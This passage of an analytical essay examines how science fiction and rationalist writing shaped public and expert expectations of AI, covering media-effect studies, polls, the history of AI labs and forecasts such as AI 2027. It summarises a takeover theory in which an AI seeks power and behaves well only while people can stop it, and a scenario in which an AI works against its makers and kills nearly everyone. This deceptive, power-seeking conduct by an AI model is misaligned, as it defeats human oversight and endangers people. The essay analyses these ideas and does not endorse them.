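Horstmann and Krämer warn that their study can't establish cause. People who already fear robots may watch more films about dangerous ones or remember them better. The questions about fictional robots may also have reminded participants of *The Terminator* just before they said what they expected of real robots.

### Experiments that show an effect

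An experiment can separate cause from correlation by deciding at random who sees the story. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) did this in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, using an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about government conspiracies. In their first study, 37 people watched the episode before answering questions about real conspiracy theories, and 41 answered the questions first. Watching didn't make people believe the theories more. But a study of that size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, and fiction may affect beliefs about AI differently from beliefs about conspiracies.

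The largest experiments on how media affect views of AI used news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies from 2024, which recruited a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

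In the first study, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. In the third study, the rise was 0.25 on the same scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, proportionally about half as large, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

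A longer text can also change people's minds, at least briefly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, the readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the shift in views on safety testing was about 37, meaning the results were about 37 times as likely if views had shifted as if they had not. That is strong evidence of a change, but it does not show that the change was large.

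The result was inconclusive for fear of losing control of AI, which is the fear closest to the takeover films. These 97 readers also had no comparison group of their own, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers expected.

The main part of the study tested humanlike language on 718 other readers. Half read about language models that "think" and "make decisions", or about recommendation systems described in similar terms, and the other half read the same content in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views. If that holds outside the experiment, journalists who describe AI as though it were a film character may be doing less harm than critics fear, and the substance of their articles matters more.

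Both teams measured people's views immediately after the reading, so their results can't show whether the change lasted a week. A film is also longer and more vivid than a headline, but viewers know it is fiction. These experiments show that warnings presented as fact can move opinion slightly in the short term, but they provide hardly any evidence about the effect of a lifetime of science fiction.

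### When the public expects advanced AI

A 2018 survey supports the idea that the public expects too much of AI too soon. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans thought the technology had a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, a much earlier date than experts predicted.

The newest figures point the other way. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), researchers asked when AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answers in April and May were:

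| Group | Median year |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 |
| AI experts | 2030 |
| Public | 2037 |

Claude Mythos Preview could already complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate. If that length doubled every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, a decade earlier than the public forecast. Yet the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, close to the experts' 3.4. People evidently had a reasonable idea of what AI could already do, or guessed well, but greatly underestimated how fast it was improving.

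A broader question produces an earlier date. Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same share as a year before. The two surveys together imply that AI will match human intelligence only a couple of years after it learns to do a day's programming. This could be because they questioned different people, but more likely most respondents have no settled timetable and their answers depend heavily on the question. Neither survey included a question about when AI would build its own successor.

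### How worried people are, and whom they trust

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, the danger depicted in *The Terminator*. In a poll the following month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

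How worried Americans say they are about AI depends on the wording of the question. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, whereas Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% said the same about society. Gallup let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in each.

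Few Americans trust AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 3% had a lot of trust in the companies' leaders, 21% had some, and 45% had none. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Politicians do little better, since few people think either main party has an advantage in handling AI. But 86% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

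### Credulity and dismissal

If fiction made people credulous about company forecasts, they would expect advanced AI early and trust the people who predict it. The 2018 survey fits the first prediction, as does Horstmann and Krämer's finding that people who had seen more robots, mostly in fiction and the news, expected real ones to be more skilled. But the public now expects slower progress than experts do, and three-quarters of people have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In Public First's poll, 44% of Americans didn't know that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, so they couldn't have been credulous about that plan.

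Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interprets a Politico poll as showing that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. But someone can believe those warnings and still think the leaders are exaggerating how soon they will finish building AI. Fiction doesn't encourage much faith in AI's makers either. In *R.U.R.*, the factory keeps selling robots after the danger is visible, and in the later *Terminator* films a company's research leads to Skynet.

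The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a thought experiment in which a machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* dismisses it as "very early science fiction indeed" and says that Bostrom expects machines to be hostile, although the paperclip machine needs no hostility to do its damage. The columnist seems to have rejected a film villain instead of Bostrom's argument.

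One columnist can't show what the public does, though, and the polls make it hard to believe that most people dismiss the warnings. Fiction could still have that effect on the 25% who told Quinnipiac they were not concerned, or make the others less worried.

Recent changes in opinion probably have little to do with films. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose by eight points in a year, and by eleven among adults under 30, and a film as old as *The Terminator* can't easily explain such a recent change. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, though both groups have presumably seen much the same films. News, politics and fear for jobs explain these differences better. Old stories might still affect how people interpret the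 news, but none of these polls can measure that.

The evidence therefore counts against the strong version of both complaints, but fiction may still have a weaker effect in either direction. In a better test, researchers would show some people a film about an AI takeover and others an unrelated thriller, then give everyone Clark's forecast a month later. They would ask separately how likely the forecast was to come true and whether governments should prepare for it. If the film made people more credulous, its viewers would rate the forecast as more likely than the other group did. If it made them more dismissive, they would rate it as less likely and be less supportive of preparing for it.

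A forecast's resemblance to a film is no reason to accept or reject it. Čapek and the makers of *The Terminator* would have told the same stories whether or not AI was going to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Public worry adds little evidence, because much of it may come from the companies' own warnings.

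## How rationalist writing reached companies, press and governments

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, published the idea behind today's forecasts of recursive self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which came out three years after the paper.

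Good mentioned control only in passing. The rationalist community, the writers and readers around the website LessWrong, made it the centre of a theory of AI takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded an institute in 2000 to bring superintelligence about sooner. He then decided that it would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set the theory out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). It has four main steps:

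1. An AI that is good enough at AI research improves itself and soon leaves people far behind.
2. Intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a system could plan brilliantly and want almost anything.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and hard to reach after a shutdown. Such a system would therefore have a reason to seek power whatever it wanted.
4. A system that understands its situation will behave well for as long as people can stop it, and no longer.

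Jack Clark's forecast depends only on a weak version of the theory's first step, in which an AI builds one successor. Someone could accept his date without accepting the rest of the theory, or accept the rest but think the first step is decades away.

### How the theory reached the companies

Yudkowsky's institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind, and on that trip they approached Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who donated to the institute. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had started to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays.

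Two of OpenAI's founders read Bostrom's book before they started the company. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014 and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, three months before he wrote to Musk about developing AI before Google did. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

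Anthropic is linked to the rationalists mostly through money and staff. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Most of the next round came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. He supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and overlaps heavily with the rationalists. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and helped it give OpenAI $30 million in 2017, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, used to work at Yudkowsky's institute.

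In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story on LessWrong about how AI would develop up to 2026. Much of it came true, and OpenAI hired him about a year after he wrote it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The company may also have influenced him. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that his median date for AGI fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined.

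Company forecasts and rationalist forecasts are therefore not independent sources. Altman and Kokotajlo both expect AI to transform the world soon partly because they have read the same books and, for a while, both worked at OpenAI. METR is also a less independent check than it looks. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and Christiano had been writing for LessWrong for years. People who have read so much of the same work could easily overlook the same problems.

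The overlap is only partial. Legg has traced his interest in AGI to a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the growth of computing power and was much more optimistic about the result than Yudkowsky.

### Three recent works

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", mostly by extending trends. Computing power for training was roughly tripling each year, and better algorithms had about the same effect. Together these would increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in the four years from GPT-4 to 2027. He expected automated researchers to follow, and to fit a decade of progress into a year or less. He also expected the American government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in a race with China.

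The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes Aschenbrenner's essay as widely read in policy circles, and Ivanka Trump recommended it online. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objected that he underestimated how hard it would be to find enough electricity and data. Others doubted that China was racing at all. In early 2026 Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's chips, which seems inconsistent with trying to win a race.

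*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story that follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month from mid-2025. Its AI takes over coding in early 2027, China steals the model, and by December the AI is better than the best people at every intellectual task. A former employee leaks signs that the AI is working against its makers, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control, with a good deal of luck. The team spent nearly a year on the predictions, then Scott Alexander, a popular rationalist blogger, rewrote them as a narrative.

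The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, and that the team gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #117* that JD Vance, the American vice-president, had read it. Ross Douthat, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, said the scenario gave him about two hours of dark thoughts before he had to go back to tariffs and the new pope. In China, Sina Finance and 澎湃新闻 ran an article about the scenario whose timeline left out everything about China.

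The story's most technical critics objected to the forecasting model behind it. Peter Johnson, a LessWrong commenter, showed that one version predicted AGI within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start, even if it was only as capable as "a sloth with an abacus". The team replied that the model should not be applied to such a case, but admitted that it had built that part of the model quickly and should have made clear how much depended on it. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, objected that the intelligence explosion needed research to go about 250 times faster, which a single bottleneck could prevent. Ryan Greenblatt answered that an AI better than every human researcher leaves no human work to act as a bottleneck, so Newman would need to show that computing power is one. Greenblatt's reply applies only once AI has reached that level, so Newman's objection is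 stronger for the period before then.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book is a polemic for a general audience, with parables and a short story about an AI takeover. It claims that superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everybody, and it calls for an international ban. It became a New York Times bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the American central bank, endorsed it, as did Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre.

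Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thought the book relied too heavily on analogies with evolution and on the assumption of a sudden jump in ability that would leave no time to learn from smaller failures. This disagreement matters because the two men come from closely related movements and both accept that AI is dangerous. The book also deliberately gives no date for the arrival of superintelligence, so it does not support OpenAI's or Clark's dates, though readers often group it with works that do.

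### How the dated forecasts have fared

Outside scorecards of *Situational Awareness* are fairly favorable. One from mid-2026 rates three of eight major predictions as on track (ability, the growth of effective computing power, and investment, which exceeded the essay's forecast), one as wrong, two as unresolved and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was about open models, which anyone can download. Aschenbrenner expected them to fade as American companies guarded their secrets, but the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind.

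Another scorecard, from March 2026, listed revenue as his clearest miss. His extrapolation had a company earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026, but the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. Anthropic's sales reached a rate of about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so his figure was too high by less than a factor of two. Claude did much of the research for both scorecards, and both leave open the main question of whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

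In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on a leading coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months and arrive around May 2029.

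The story also overstated the leading company's advantage. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead, while the team estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. Max Harms of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had made this objection in 2025 in his review, *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The review otherwise praised the scenario, especially its emphasis on recursive self-improvement.

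By August the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026. This had not happened, so the team marked the section "China Wakes Up" as a miss. The largest numerical error was in how many people would name AI as an important problem in surveys.

Meanwhile the forecasters kept changing their own dates. These are the median years in which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another member of the team, expected AGI:

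| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart when they published. Lifland says he used to discount early dates because people who choose to work on AI safety are more likely to believe them. In mid-2024 he moved his own median from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending so much time with people who expected AGI sooner. By his account, some of the agreement between the two men came from the influence of the people around him rather than from evidence.

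Nobody on the AI 2027 team had 2027 as their median forecast for AGI when the scenario came out. It was roughly the most likely single year, which can be earlier than the median because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. In January 2026, several newspapers compared that most likely year with a new median and reported a much bigger retreat than had happened. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years. The team shares some of the blame for the confusion because it chose the title.

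Then METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration METR attributed to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Their own latest model had given such a high figure less than a 4% chance. That model was developed from their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), which had put full coding automation three to five years later than the models behind the scenario, in large part because they had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automated. By METR's figures, their earlier expectation was closer to the truth.

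The November comparison covers one measure, while the earlier grades averaged many, so it doesn't show that the scenario as a whole is ahead of schedule. In August, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Three months later it was five months ahead, mainly because METR had seen better data. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, most or all of that lead disappears. Still, the team now gives AI a 35% to 65% chance of being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who changed their forecast dates after the same report. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

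### Why a detailed story feels likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. But an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension, because it is only one of the ways a suspension could happen. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion makes the whole prediction less likely, but it also supplies a cause, which makes the suspension easier to imagine.

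If a story needs six developments, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. *AI 2027* also gives its AI a particular set of goals. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving those goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Adding a detail with a 15% chance to the six-step story would lower its overall chance to about 4%.

The rationalists knew all this. Yudkowsky wrote about the Polish experiment in 2007 and warned that extra details make a prediction less likely to come true. He has also warned about the opposite mistake of splitting an event into many steps and giving each too low a probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The hurdles weren't independent,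 since a candidate who clears the first three can probably clear the rest.

The 4% in the example is also the chance of one exact story, and a takeover could happen in many other ways. Twenty different stories with a 2% chance each would add up to 40%. A critic who shows that the exact story in *AI 2027* is very unlikely has therefore shown little about whether AI will take over research or anything else.

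Lifland concedes that his team tried to get the main developments right and then had to fill in the rest with details that would each probably be wrong. He thinks scenarios are still worth writing because vague predictions are hard to argue with and impossible to grade. The team also learned from writing the story, because they tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which people had more than a few months to make AI safe, and couldn't find a version of international politics that made it believable.

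He also points out that choosing the most likely event at every step produces an unlikely story. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance each month, the best guess for any month is that it won't happen. But over the scenario's 32 months, the chance of at least one such event is about 62%. The same applies to delays. A market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest might each have a 30% chance, so the story would leave out all three, even though the chance of at least one is about 66%. The team gives this as one reason its median was later than its most likely year.

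Lifland also argues that a story is more compelling than an abstract case and makes the danger feel real. That is true, but it reflects the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a story seem more likely when it can only make it less so. A detailed scenario is useful for experts who want something specific to dispute, but risky for readers who finish it believing that events will go roughly as described. Jan Kulveit, a skeptic, bet $800 against $100 that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than the rougher story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

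### Does it matter where the ideas came from?

Critics sometimes dismiss the subject because of its origins. Yudkowsky grew up on science fiction and has written a long Harry Potter novel to teach people to reason. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, taught mathematics and wrote science fiction professionally. Belsunces Gonçalves traces the promise of AGI to technologists and investors who share a political outlook, including longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future.

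An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1932, the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which countries fight with atomic bombs. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who dismissed his idea because it had come from a novel would have been wrong. The novel gave no evidence that a chain reaction was possible, but later experiments on uranium did.

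The origin of a belief matters when the belief is used as evidence. People at Anthropic who had believed in an intelligence explosion since they were students might expect one whatever their data showed. But the time their agents take to finish a task doesn't depend on whether they have heard of Yudkowsky. A reader can therefore heavily discount their shared belief and still take the measurements seriously.

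The subculture is also less uniform than its critics suggest. Its members' forecast dates have differed by decades, and some of the most damaging criticism of *AI 2027* appeared on the subculture's own forums. This disagreement shows that members do more than repeat their founders' views, though not that they form their views independently of one another.

### Do the stories bring about the race?

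Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, objected to *AI 2027* days after it came out. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that a smooth narrative from people with excellent forecasting credentials makes one future feel inevitable, and so discourages readers from changing it. She found it bleak that the scenario left humanity's fate to a few committee votes. Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence, though Huang thinks he underrates his influence. He also said that policy proposals would make more sense once people understood where things were heading.

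The best evidence for her view is that warnings about AI helped to produce new companies competing to build it. Yudkowsky wanted people to be careful with AGI, but by Altman's account he got many of them interested in building it. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they were afraid of what Google might do, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they didn't trust it with the technology. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that investors who see themselves as protecting humanity's future can treat taking an extreme risk as an ethical duty.

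Yet most of the technical advances came from outside the rationalist community. Academics in Toronto built the 2012 image-recognition system that began the deep learning boom, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Without the rationalists, fewer people would have explicitly set out to build AGI, and the present competition might have started some years later, but it would probably still have started.

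The evidence about governments is weaker. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The timing suggests that the essay may have had some influence, but the commission was already worried about China, and the US government has not set up the project Aschenbrenner predicted. Vance's reaction to *AI 2027* is consistent with the scenario encouraging either caution or a race. He was willing to discuss a pause, which hardly any senior politician had done, and immediately wondered whether China would pause too. The Chinese government apparently did not step up its AI effort when the scenario said it would, as might have been expected if the scenario had provoked the race it describes.

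A forecast can also fail because people act on it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want companies to stop before AI takes over their research, and if enough people listen, their forecast won't come true. Since August the team has dealt with this by predicting only what will happen if development goes as fast as the technology allows. This makes the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to slow down, but much harder to score, because after any real slowdown, whatever the reason, the team could say that the condition was never met.
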